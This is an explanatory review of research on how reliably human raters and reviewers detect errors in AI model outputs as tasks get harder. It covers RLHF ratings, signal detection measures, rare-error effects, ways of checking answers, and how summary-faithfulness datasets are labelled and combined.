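# How well people catch errors in AI outputs as tasks get harder

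## What counts as catching an error, and how it is measured

People judge the outputs of AI models in two main settings. AI companies pay people to rate a model's answers and then train the model on the ratings. Professionals read a model's draft, such as a summary, a clinical note or a piece of code, before they use it. Researchers often call the people in both settings raters, and raters are supposed to notice when an output is wrong. To measure how often they do, researchers usually show them outputs already known to be right or wrong and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

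In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve university-educated people with teaching experience watched a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narration wrongly placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, an early stage of the division; cells copy their DNA before the division starts. All twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked on not knowing enough to judge the point. An AI judge that the researchers had built to score teaching videos flagged the mistake.

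### Where the judgments go

The same lapse on a chatbot's answer can have wider effects, because the rater's verdict may become training data. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several outputs for one request, and raters score or rank them. Engineers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. The reward model then scores many new outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the original model towards outputs that score well.

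No step in this loop directly checks whether an answer is correct. If a rater accepts a wrong answer, the reward model learns from it as an example of a good answer, and can apply the same judgment to outputs that no person reads. Wen and colleagues have tested whether RLHF itself makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. Some training sets label individual steps of reasoning, so that a reward model can learn to judge the working as well as the final answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, PRM800K, which holds 800,000 human labels on steps of mathematical reasoning. When the rater is the last check before use, an accepted error goes directly into the patient's record or the codebase.

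McAleese and colleagues also looked for accepted errors in ChatGPT's own training data. They took answers that a first rater had called "flawless" and ran a critic, a model that writes down faults, over them. Where the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of those cases they said it had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and critics also invent faults that can sway a reader. Even so, some of the "flawless" answers seem to have had real problems, and a second rating without a critique seems to find few of them.

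### Ground truth

To say that a rater missed an error, a researcher needs an independent verdict on the output. Ground truth is the best independent verdict available. It may come from an answer key, tests run on code, experts working without a time limit, or a program that checks a proof line by line.

These substitutes differ a lot in quality, and the raters' own consensus is particularly risky. All twelve raters wrongly judged the explanation in the meiosis video to be accurate, so a ground truth built from their consensus would have recorded it as accurate and counted no missed errors. Dong and colleagues instead had one researcher settle the ground truth after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI judge's comments. Because seeing the AI's opinion could have biased that researcher, they reran the analysis with four alternative ground truths computed from the experts'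 unaided scores. Their main result on how well experts spot bad AI output barely changed.

Expert verdicts are expensive, and sometimes the experts can't certify an item. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, is a collection of long worked solutions with expert annotations. In its 2026 conference version, the annotators marked 222 of 319 solutions to medical exam questions as reliable enough to use, and 120 of 192 solutions to questions about Lojban, an artificial language.

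Recchia and colleagues also separate rejecting a flawed solution from rejecting it for the right reason. They score AI judges on both, and one of their coding sets consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misdescribe what is wrong with it. A "detection" may therefore refer to the whole output or to the particular mistake. If a judge rejects a bad proof because of a harmless step, that counts as a catch under the first definition and a miss under the second. The reason matters if somebody is going to repair the output, or if the same bad reason will mislead the judge next time. It may not matter much for a single example if the verdict is used only as a negative label for training a reward model.

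A ground truth can also be too narrow. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a test in which AI judges flagged answers that had avoided a false claim the researchers had introduced. Under the answer key, those flags counted as false alarms. People reviewed 25 of them and found that 22 of the answers contained some other, genuine error.

### Four outcomes and their names

With a ground truth in hand, every accept-or-reject judgment falls into one of four boxes.

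| | Rater rejects the output | Rater accepts the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is wrong | Detection | Miss |
| Output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs (or of individual mistakes) that raters flag. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accept, which is one minus the detection rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Because each rate is calculated from only the wrong outputs or only the correct ones, none of the three depends on how many outputs were wrong.

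Papers use other names for these, sometimes with opposite meanings. Many, including *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), call an accepted wrong answer a "false positive", because "positive" means that the rater judged the answer correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* uses "false positive" for roughly the reverse, a flag on an answer that avoided the introduced error. Dong and colleagues use it for an AI score that is too generous. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which concerns people who receive AI recommendations, uses "false alarm" only for accepting bad advice. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check which event each figure counts.

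### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of judgments that match the ground truth, is a poor measure of error-catching when most outputs are right. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a rater who accepts everything without reading is 90% accurate but catches no errors. Zhu and colleagues make this point with the same figure.

It gets worse when one puts in a rater who is actually trying. In a further part of their study, Dong and colleagues showed the twelve experts the AI judge's scores for the videos, after replacing some of the scores with bad ones. The experts flagged 44% of the bad scores and 10% of the good ones. Suppose raters with those two rates worked through a pile in which 10% of outputs were wrong. Their accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.44, or about 85%, which is lower than the accuracy of the person who never looked. Yet they would have done something useful: among the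 outputs they accepted, the share of wrong ones would have dropped from 10% to about 6.5%. (Only a third of their flags would point at a real error, which is a different sort of cost.)

Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging within four groups of answers and weighting the groups equally. They split answers into right and wrong, then split each of those by whether a rater judges the answer correctly without seeing the model's explanation. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

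### Ability and leniency

Detection and false alarm rates don't by themselves explain why a rater misses errors. Two raters may both miss half of the errors, one because they can't tell good outputs from bad, the other because they can tell fairly well but hesitate to report a problem. These two causes need different remedies, and signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to the oversight of AI.

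The picture behind it is simple. Every output gives the rater some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so there are two overlapping bell curves. The rater sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and flags whatever falls above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their common spread. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold sits from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

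d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the rater can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag outputs as wrong. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to language models' decisions, uses the standard label "conservative" for a positive c. For a rater looking for errors, "conservative" means lenient towards the AI.

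Three invented raters show how the measures come apart.

| Rater | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Cleo | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Ben misses far more errors than Ada, but his d′ is almost the same as hers. His extra misses come from leniency, so asking him to flag more freely should help him catch many of those errors. Cleo has the same detection rate as Ben but can barely tell wrong outputs from right ones. If she flags more freely, she will catch more errors, but mostly because she will reject more outputs overall, including correct ones.

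The experts in Dong and colleagues' study resemble Ben more than Cleo. Their detection rate of 0.44 and false alarm rate of 0.10 give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have caught roughly 71% of the bad scores but rejected 29% of the good ones. Part of that leniency comes from how the researchers analyzed the responses. The experts rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or a 2 as a flag. If they had also counted a 3, neither rate could have fallen, and c would probably have changed even though the experts' opinions were the same. Although the experts flagged bad scores much more often than good ones, they revised their own ratings almost as often where the AI's score was good (17%) as where it was bad (21%).

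An acceptance rate alone can't separate bias, meaning a general readiness to accept answers, from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged AI-generated answers with different kinds of supporting information, and average acceptance ranged from about 65% to about 87% across groups. A difference that large suggests the information changed people's general readiness to accept answers, but confirming this requires measuring separately how often they rejected wrong answers (detections) and correct ones (false alarms).

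The formulas don't work for a rater who never flags anything, because both rates are zero and z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix replaces a zero rate with 1/(2N), where N is the number of outputs of that kind. With 50 wrong and 50 right outputs, this correctly gives the rater a d′ of 0. With 10 wrong and 90 right, it gives the same rater a d′ of about 0.9, which is purely an artefact of the fix. A d′ based on few wrong outputs is therefore somewhat suspect.

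### What makes a task hard

Testing how error detection changes as tasks get harder requires a measure of difficulty, and studies use different ones. The most direct is the human failure rate, which is the share of people in a stated group who get the task wrong. Zhou and colleagues, in a *Nature* study of model reliability, scale difficulty by how likely people are to fail. The measure always depends on the group, since a question that most undergraduates get wrong may be routine for a pharmacist.

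Solving time, meaning how long a competent person needs to finish a task, works well as a measure of difficulty for programming and other long tasks. However, it can make a task seem hard when it is only long. Copying out a large table takes hours, but almost anyone can do it.

The rater's own confidence is easy to collect but sometimes misleading. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) combines it with the failure rate. The paper uses 30 two-choice questions on which people had both low accuracy and low confidence, which was confirmed by having a separate group of participants answer them in advance. Using both measures makes sense because confidence alone would classify a question as easy when people are sure of the wrong answer, and raters may be least likely to look into those errors.

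Distance from the rater's field better reflects what a company faces when it hires raters. A related research design, called "sandwiching", uses tasks on which the model beats unaided raters but not experts, so that the experts can supply the ground truth. This design stops working once no expert is better than the model.

These measures mostly describe how hard a task is to do. Checking can be easier, and McAleese and colleagues point out that RLHF relies on this. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure the difficulty of checking separately, by whether a rater who sees only the question and the answer judges the answer correctly. A sudoku takes longer to solve than to check. But checking a long legal argument with one invented precedent may take nearly as long as writing it, or even longer.

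### Planted and natural errors

These studies use both planted and natural errors. Researchers insert the planted errors, so they know where each one is, while natural errors are ones the model made by itself. In one natural error that McAleese and colleagues print, ChatGPT wrote code to keep users inside a folder called "/safedir", but the code checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so a folder with a similar name would also pass.

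Planting errors is an easy way to establish ground truth, and raters agree more when there is a known bug to look for. But the detection rate depends partly on which errors the researchers plant. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts caught 29% of the bad scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, so larger planted errors would have produced a higher detection rate. The researchers also left out any planted error that a rater could not verify from the video alone. That was sensible for a fair test, but it excluded the kind of mistake that all twelve experts had accepted in the meiosis video.

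The bias can go in either direction. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) covers automated checks on database queries, with no people involved. Some checks stopped every planted error of the kind they targeted and the rest stopped 70% to 90%, but the whole system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced. The planted errors came from the same checklist as the checks, which probably explains much of the gap.

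McAleese and colleagues found the reverse with code. Their contractors had access to a critic model while planting bugs, and were told to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The resulting bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in the comparison set, but that set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught. Studies of natural errors generally have this problem, because researchers can count only the errors that somebody eventually found. The subtlest errors are left out of the denominator, which makes the detection rate look higher than it is.

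### When errors are rare

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that started research on how rarity changes the way people search. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, people's miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

Some of this is sensible. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply signal detection theory to people checking AI-assisted work. They note that the best threshold depends on how rare errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 10% of outputs are wrong and Ada, whose d′ is 1.68, only wants to maximize her accuracy, her best c is in theory about 1.3. She would then catch 32% of the errors instead of 80%, but her accuracy would rise from 80% to about 92%. Her old neutral threshold is best only if a miss is nine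 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that pays raters for accuracy on mostly correct outputs therefore gives them a reason to be lenient.

Experiments are consistent with this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's thresholds shifted towards reporting that nothing was there by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller.

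It is uncertain how far this applies to people reading AI text, mainly because raters of AI outputs often don't learn whether they were right. The shift was larger when people got that feedback after every trial. In McAleese and colleagues' data collection, a more experienced reviewer looked over a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes shift the opposite way and expand the rare category to include borderline cases. For a rater, that would mean flagging trivial problems.

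*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues from the visual search findings that as models improve, the remaining errors become rarer, reviewers miss a larger share of them, and checking may get more expensive. It is plausible that reviewers miss a larger share of rarer errors, but it doesn't follow that more errors get through. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, when targets fell from 50% of images to 1%, searchers missed 30% of them instead of 7%, yet images with a missed target fell from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%. Higher volume can undo that gain. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency: if AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

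The share of wrong outputs in a study matters a lot when interpreting its detection rates. Half of the answers in Zhu and colleagues' human study were wrong, as were about a quarter of the scores in Dong and colleagues' detection test. If raters of text become more lenient when errors are rare, as people searching images do, detection rates from studies like these will be too high for a model that is wrong one time in a hundred.

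## How a person finds a mistake in a model's answer

A rater can check an answer by solving the task again, comparing the answer with a source, running a test, looking for contradictions inside the answer, recalling a fact that conflicts with it, or just judging it by how it looks. These methods require different knowledge and amounts of time, and an error that is obvious with one may be undetectable with another. A detection rate doesn't show which methods raters used to find errors.

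People choose how to check an answer partly by the kind of task. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 211 undergraduates after each of seven computing assignments. Most used more than one way of checking. Testing was more common on structured tasks, and web search was more common on open-ended ones. The students were in a course that taught them to check, and they reported their own habits, so the survey doesn't show how many errors they found.

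### What each route needs

Solving the task again is the most thorough way to find a mistake. It can expose almost any error in a final answer, but it takes about as long as doing the task and requires the ability to do it. If difficulty is measured by how often people fail a task, this method by definition works less well as tasks get harder. It also helps little when many answers are acceptable, since two good summaries of the same article will differ anyway.

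Comparing an answer with a source requires careful reading but less subject knowledge. It catches misquotations, wrong dates and invented references, but not a bad inference that the source doesn't discuss, and the rater must have the source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers containing something a user could check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers, though the logs don't show whether they looked anything up elsewhere, and asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is not an independent check. Having to find the source can cancel the benefit of using a model. A participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped asking models for research papers because sorting through the invented ones took at least as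 long as finding the right information.

A test can be quick, and the person running it doesn't need to understand how the model got its answer. But it covers only the cases somebody thought to try. ChatGPT's code with the "/safedir" bug would pass a test with one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder. It would fail only if the tester thought to try a folder with a similar name. Programmers' simple unit tests have the same limit. There may be no test for an essay or a piece of advice.

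A person can look for contradictions using only the answer itself, but this can't expose a false story that is consistent throughout. The work also grows quickly with the number of statements, because any statement might conflict with any other. Ten statements make 45 pairs, and forty make 780. Sometimes people also look for contradictions between the answer and other sources. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) describes 14 people using a language model to query databases. Seven opened the linked entries behind an answer, and five checked whether related entries agreed with it. They cross-checked related entries more often in a database they didn't know well, where they felt less able to judge the answer directly.

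Recalling a fact takes no time, but it works only for facts the rater happens to know.

People can spot garbled or off-topic answers from a surface impression, without knowing the subject or spending time on it. That impression may matter more for whether they go on to check the answer in other ways. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) checked answers only if they seemed "wrong or unclear". Someone with that habit won't check a wrong answer that reads well. Another participant had a better rule, and checked more when a mistake would matter more or when they knew too little to judge the answer.

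In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how impressions affect judgment. Three evaluators judged four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds, and two analysts then studied their scores and comments. The evaluators tended to credit long answers and answers with many references, even when the references were outdated or irrelevant. They also struggled to notice contradictions. For example, when asked to plan a trip to see the cherry blossom in Japan for someone who could travel only in mid-May, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat recommended three blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported problems of this kind.

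All five people belonged to one research group, and the study gives no detection rates. It is useful because it describes how readers who knew they were evaluating chatbots still missed errors.

### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose somebody asks a model for the factors of 8,051. Finding them by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but a person can check an answer such as 83 × 97, which is right, or 83 × 87, which is wrong, with one multiplication. If the model wrongly answers that 8,051 is prime, there is nothing to multiply, and a rater without a computer has to search for a factor, which was the original task. The effort of checking therefore depends on the answer as well as on the question.

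A quoted passage is like the factorisation. The model may have had to go through a long document to pick it out, but a rater can search for the words in seconds. (This confirms the wording and not the use made of it, since the next sentence in the document may take it back.)

A rater who checks an answer sentence by sentence will miss an omission if every sentence is true. To notice what is missing, the rater needs some idea of a complete answer, which means reading the whole source, solving the task or already knowing the subject. Omissions are especially serious in clinical drafts. Raters may also disagree about what a complete answer contains. When Oliveira's evaluators scored the relevance of a travel plan, one gave it the lowest score and another an average one, both because it lacked a timetable. The third gave it the highest score without comment. The analysts objected instead that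 the plan left no spare time before the meeting at the destination. On another question, an evaluator objected that a chatbot had named only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics when there had been several. The evaluator had to know about the others to notice the gap, but the analysts thought the objection unfair because the question had asked for only one.

Answers that accept a false premise are hard to catch for a similar reason. In their last round, Oliveira and colleagues asked about things that don't exist, including a summit on AI and democracy in Brussels. Gemini, Google's chatbot, described the summit as a real event and listed its outcomes. It cited credible documents on the right topics, but none was about the summit. A rater who opened them would have found nothing obviously wrong. Even after searching for the summit and finding nothing, a rater would have had to decide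 whether that meant it never happened. Asked about an invented UNESCO charter, Gemini correctly replied that the charter didn't exist, then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. The analysts counted the list as misleading speculation, which none of the evaluators had reported. That seems a less serious miss, since the answer corrected the premise.

Readers also repair false premises without noticing. The clearest case is a study by Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, in which volunteers worked through undergraduate mathematics problems with language models on the researchers' CheckMate platform. After the study began, the researchers learned that two of their theorems were misstated, and they left them in to see who would notice. One misstatement required fractions close to any given irrational number to be positive,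 which is impossible if the number is negative. Experienced participants tended to replace the printed conditions with the ones they remembered, and the researchers found no significant difference in how people handled these two problems. The mistakes were in the problems and not in a model's output, but a rater who knows what an answer ought to say could also mentally correct a model's error and miss it.

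A long argument with one bad step is also hard to check. An argument fails if any step fails, so a rater can't safely accept it after checking only most of the steps. One CheckMate participant admitted to often being too lazy to check long proofs. Another compared checking to marking homework, which is easy when everything is right or everything is wrong, and harder when valid arguments surround a mistake.

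### One mistake at three levels of difficulty

William Hart, a number theorist and co-author of the CheckMate paper, describes a GPT-4 mistake that is small enough to follow in full. The first two versions here are invented simplifications of it.

In the easiest case, someone asks what 1 + 3⁴ is, and the model answers 81 because it leaves out the 1. The rater can catch the mistake by doing the sum, using a calculator or remembering that 3⁴ alone is 81. The only methods that don't help are judging by how the answer looks and searching for contradictions, since a single number can't contradict itself.

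In the next version, a is any odd number, written as 2k + 1. The task is to rewrite 1 + aⁿ with some multiples of 4 gathered into a single term, 4s, where s is a whole number. The right answer is 2 + 2kn + 4s, but the model leaves out the 1 again and writes 1 + 2kn + 4s. Few people could recall this formula, and deriving it takes the binomial theorem, the rule for expanding powers of a sum. A rater can find the expansion of aⁿ in a textbook but still has to notice that the 1 is missing. Testing the answer with numbers is still easy. If a is 3 and n is 2, then k is 1 and 1 + aⁿ is 10. The model's formula gives 5 + 4s, which is odd for any s, so it can't equal 10.

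The hardest version, which GPT-4 faced, is to prove that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no solutions in integers when n and m are both greater than 1. GPT-4 tried to derive a contradiction by assuming a solution exists. It correctly observed that a must be odd and expanded aⁿ, but then wrote 1 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ, leaving out the 1 that the original equation adds to aⁿ. Hart calls this a "beguiling step that a human might overlook".

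Most of the remaining ways to find the mistake fail because the theorem is true. Testing the theorem with numbers turns up no counterexample. A rater who works out a proof, or finds one in a book, reaches the same conclusion as the model, and one who remembers the theorem is reassured. The left side of GPT-4's equation is odd and the right side is even, so the equation is impossible, but a rater reading a proof by contradiction expects an impossibility and may take this one for the end of the proof. The rater can still redo the algebra on that line, or put numbers into it as before, but only if they suspect that line or check every line. When Hart asked GPT-4 to correct itself, it didn't find the mistake.

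### Believing an answer and being able to prove it

In the CheckMate study, people sometimes accepted errors of this sort. In April 2023, volunteers ranging from undergraduates to professors worked with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all since superseded. Before each problem, they rated their confidence that they could solve it alone from 0 to 6. They then rated the correctness of every response. Some participants whose confidence was 3 or below rated a wrong response "completely correct", the top of the scale. One such response gave the degree of a polynomial as n instead of n + 1. Another included an unjustified claim that a matrix must equal its own transpose (its reflection across the diagonal). Another participant recalled asking for a closer estimate than the standard one in an approximation problem. The model supplied one, and the participant realized that it was false only when rereading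 the conversation.

The researchers don't report how often such cases occurred or compare them with the ratings of confident participants. The study therefore shows that unsure participants sometimes accept wrong mathematics. It is plausible that they do so more often than confident participants, but the study doesn't establish this.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, put numbers on a related gap. They surveyed students and staff at a German university in three waves over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each wave included the same four problems, which people could solve with or without ChatGPT. Participants reported whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The results for the third wave were:

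| Problem | Thought the solution was correct | Said they could prove it | Gave a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of 150 | 100% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Identifying a right-angled triangle | 93.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Probability over two draws | 88.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Maximizing profit under constraints | 93.8% | 80.0% | 47.8% |

The share of people who believed an answer hardly changed as the problems got harder, while accuracy fell by half. The share who said they could prove an answer was 9 to 17 percentage points lower than the share who believed it, so some people accepted solutions they knew they couldn't verify. On the hardest problem, people also seem to have greatly overestimated their ability to prove the solution, since 80% said they could but fewer than half got it right.

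These figures are uncertain because not everyone answered every question. In a group of 23, 93.8% can only be 15 people out of 16, whereas 47.8% is 11 out of 23. The 46-point gap between belief and accuracy on the hardest problem therefore compares two different sets of people. In the first wave, slightly more people said they could prove their solution to that problem (66.7%) than thought it was correct (63.6%), which makes little sense unless different people answered the two questions or some misread them. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the third wave, reports a gap of 80.8 points. That would mean only 13% of answers were correct, which doesn't fit the count of 11 out of 23.

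Hümmer and colleagues also asked more generally whether people could check solutions to difficult problems. The share who said yes rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%, while the share using AI for such problems rose from about 52% to 74%. People joined and left between waves, there was no comparison group, and people who lost confidence may simply have judged their ability more accurately, so these changes don't establish that using AI weakened the ability to check. The researchers did not give participants a deliberately wrong solution to find, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

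## Checking summaries against their source text

To check a summary against its source article, a rater has to understand the article but needs no other knowledge of the subject. Ignorance of the subject therefore can't explain most of the errors that raters miss in this task.

A summary is factually consistent with its source if the source states or implies everything in the summary, even if the source is wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that claims water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but inconsistent with that passage.

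*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls an error in a summary "intrinsic" if it misrepresents material from the source and "extrinsic" if it adds material that isn't in the source. In one example, a BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A model's summary called Khan a former mayor, which is an intrinsic error. Another dated the election to 2016, which is an extrinsic error because the article never gives the year, although 2016 is correct.

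A rater needs only one conflicting passage to establish that a statement contradicts the source, but has to check the whole source to be sure that a statement has no support.

Maynez and colleagues had three trained raters mark the unsupported words in 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had four summaries by models and one by the BBC's journalists. The raters found unsupported material in 73% to 79% of each model's summaries and in 77% of the journalists'. The journalists had written theirs to introduce the articles, and often included facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat. Unsupported material is therefore weak evidence of an error when a person wrote the summary. It was much stronger evidence for these now-obsolete models, because when the raters looked the claims up, all three judged only 3% to 11% of each model's flagged summaries to be true.

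### Agreement beyond chance

Summaries rarely come with an answer key, so researchers often judge the quality of raters' labels by whether the raters agree. Raw agreement, like accuracy, is misleading when errors are rare. Here are two invented pairs of raters, each judging 100 statements.

| | Few errors | Many errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both raters accept | 89 | 45 |
| Both raters flag | 1 | 45 |
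| Only the first rater flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater flags | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |

Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Where errors are few, each of the two raters flags 6 statements in 100. If they flagged at random at that rate, they would both accept a statement 0.94² = 88.4% of the time and both flag it 0.06² = 0.4% of the time, so they would agree on 88.7% of statements by chance. The low kappa reflects a real problem, since both raters flagged only one of the 11 statements that at least one of them flagged.

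Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles rating scales and missing answers. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.89 for the pair with a kappa of 0.11, so an AC1 from one paper can't be meaningfully compared with a kappa from another.

None of these measures is a detection rate, because raters can all miss the same error, as they did with the meiosis video.

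### How a summary gets its label

Researchers who use raters to check summaries have to decide how much text a rater judges at once, which labels to offer, how many raters to use, how to combine their answers and what to do when they disagree. Each choice affects how many errors end up in the data.

In *LongEval* (2023), Krishna, Bransom and colleagues compared two ways of rating 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Raters either scored a whole summary or judged whether the source supported each clause, and the researchers averaged the clause judgments into a score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 14.0 for whole summaries to 7.8 for clauses. For the stories alone, it fell from 18.5 to 6.8, although different people did the two kinds of rating.

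Some of that improvement comes from averaging. If two raters each flag 2 clauses out of 20, both give the summary a score of 90, even if they flagged different clauses. Clause judgments do make each rater look at every clause, and they show where the supposed error is. Krishna and colleagues also found that judging a random half of the clauses ranked summaries in much the same order as judging all of them. That saves money when comparing systems, but it works poorly for catching errors, because a rater who skips half the clauses will miss about half the errors.

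Which labels count as errors matters just as much. Bao and colleagues call an unsupported statement "benign" if it is true or sensible enough for a reader to welcome, "questionable" if people would reasonably disagree about it, and "unwanted" otherwise. They collected 660 summaries that automatic detectors had disagreed about. GPT-4o had errors in 39% of its summaries when only unwanted statements counted, and in 66% when all three labels did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 49% to 84%, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh among the ten models.

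Finer labels also lower agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 when Bao and colleagues only separated unwanted summaries from consistent or benign ones, and 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third class. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses still finer labels, which name the type of error. If an article reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary can get the action wrong ("rejected"), what was approved ("the COVID-19 vaccine") or the circumstances ("in 2014"). The other types are pronouns that refer to the wrong thing or to nothing, false links between statements, material from outside the article, and grammar so bad that the sentence is meaningless.

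Three crowd workers judged each of 4,942 sentences from 2,250 summaries. Their judgments of whether a sentence was factual matched the majority's 91% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.58. With three raters and two labels, at least 67% of judgments must match the majority, so 91% means that all three agreed on only about 73% of the sentences. When all three called a sentence wrong, kappa for the type of error was 0.39.

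The rule for combining raters' judgments can affect the detection rate more than the raters themselves do. Suppose each of three raters catches 60% of the errors, flags 10% of the correct statements, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| A statement counts as wrong if | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all three raters flag it | 22% | 0.1% |
| at least two flag it | 65% | 3% |
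| at least one flags it | 94% | 27% |

Published datasets use all three rules. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated (the field's usual term for unsupported) only if all three raters had marked the same word, so their estimate that 73% to 79% of summaries were hallucinated is probably too low. Pagnoni and colleagues used the majority judgment. TRUE, a benchmark that converts older datasets to a common format, labels a SummEval summary inconsistent if any one of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency.

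In practice, raters' mistakes aren't independent. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that trained raters labelling sentences were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If their mistakes were independent, the second figure would have been about 92% or more, so the raters seem to have found some of the same sentences hard. In the first round of labelling, the project sent each sentence to two raters and added more, up to six, only if they disagreed. This requires fewer ratings, but if the first two raters both miss an error, no third rater checks the sentence in that round. The second round used three raters for every sample.

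Many projects let raters discuss their disagreements after rating, which greatly raises agreement. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three raters' agreement on faithfulness rose from 0.79 to 0.91. The procedure guaranteed some of the increase, because raters had to discuss scores two or more points apart until they were at most one point apart. Bao and colleagues instead encouraged raters to keep their original judgments if they were confident. Agreement was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round and rose substantially in the second. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that even experienced professionals miss errors.

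### Crowd workers and specialists

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), five crowd workers and three experts who had written papers on summarization scored the same summaries, which 16 models had generated from 100 news articles. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. In one summary of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover, the whole incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary 2.0 out of 5 for consistency and gave a faultless summary of the same story 5.0. The crowd workers gave the two summaries 3.4 and 3.8.

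The crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did at first, with an alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

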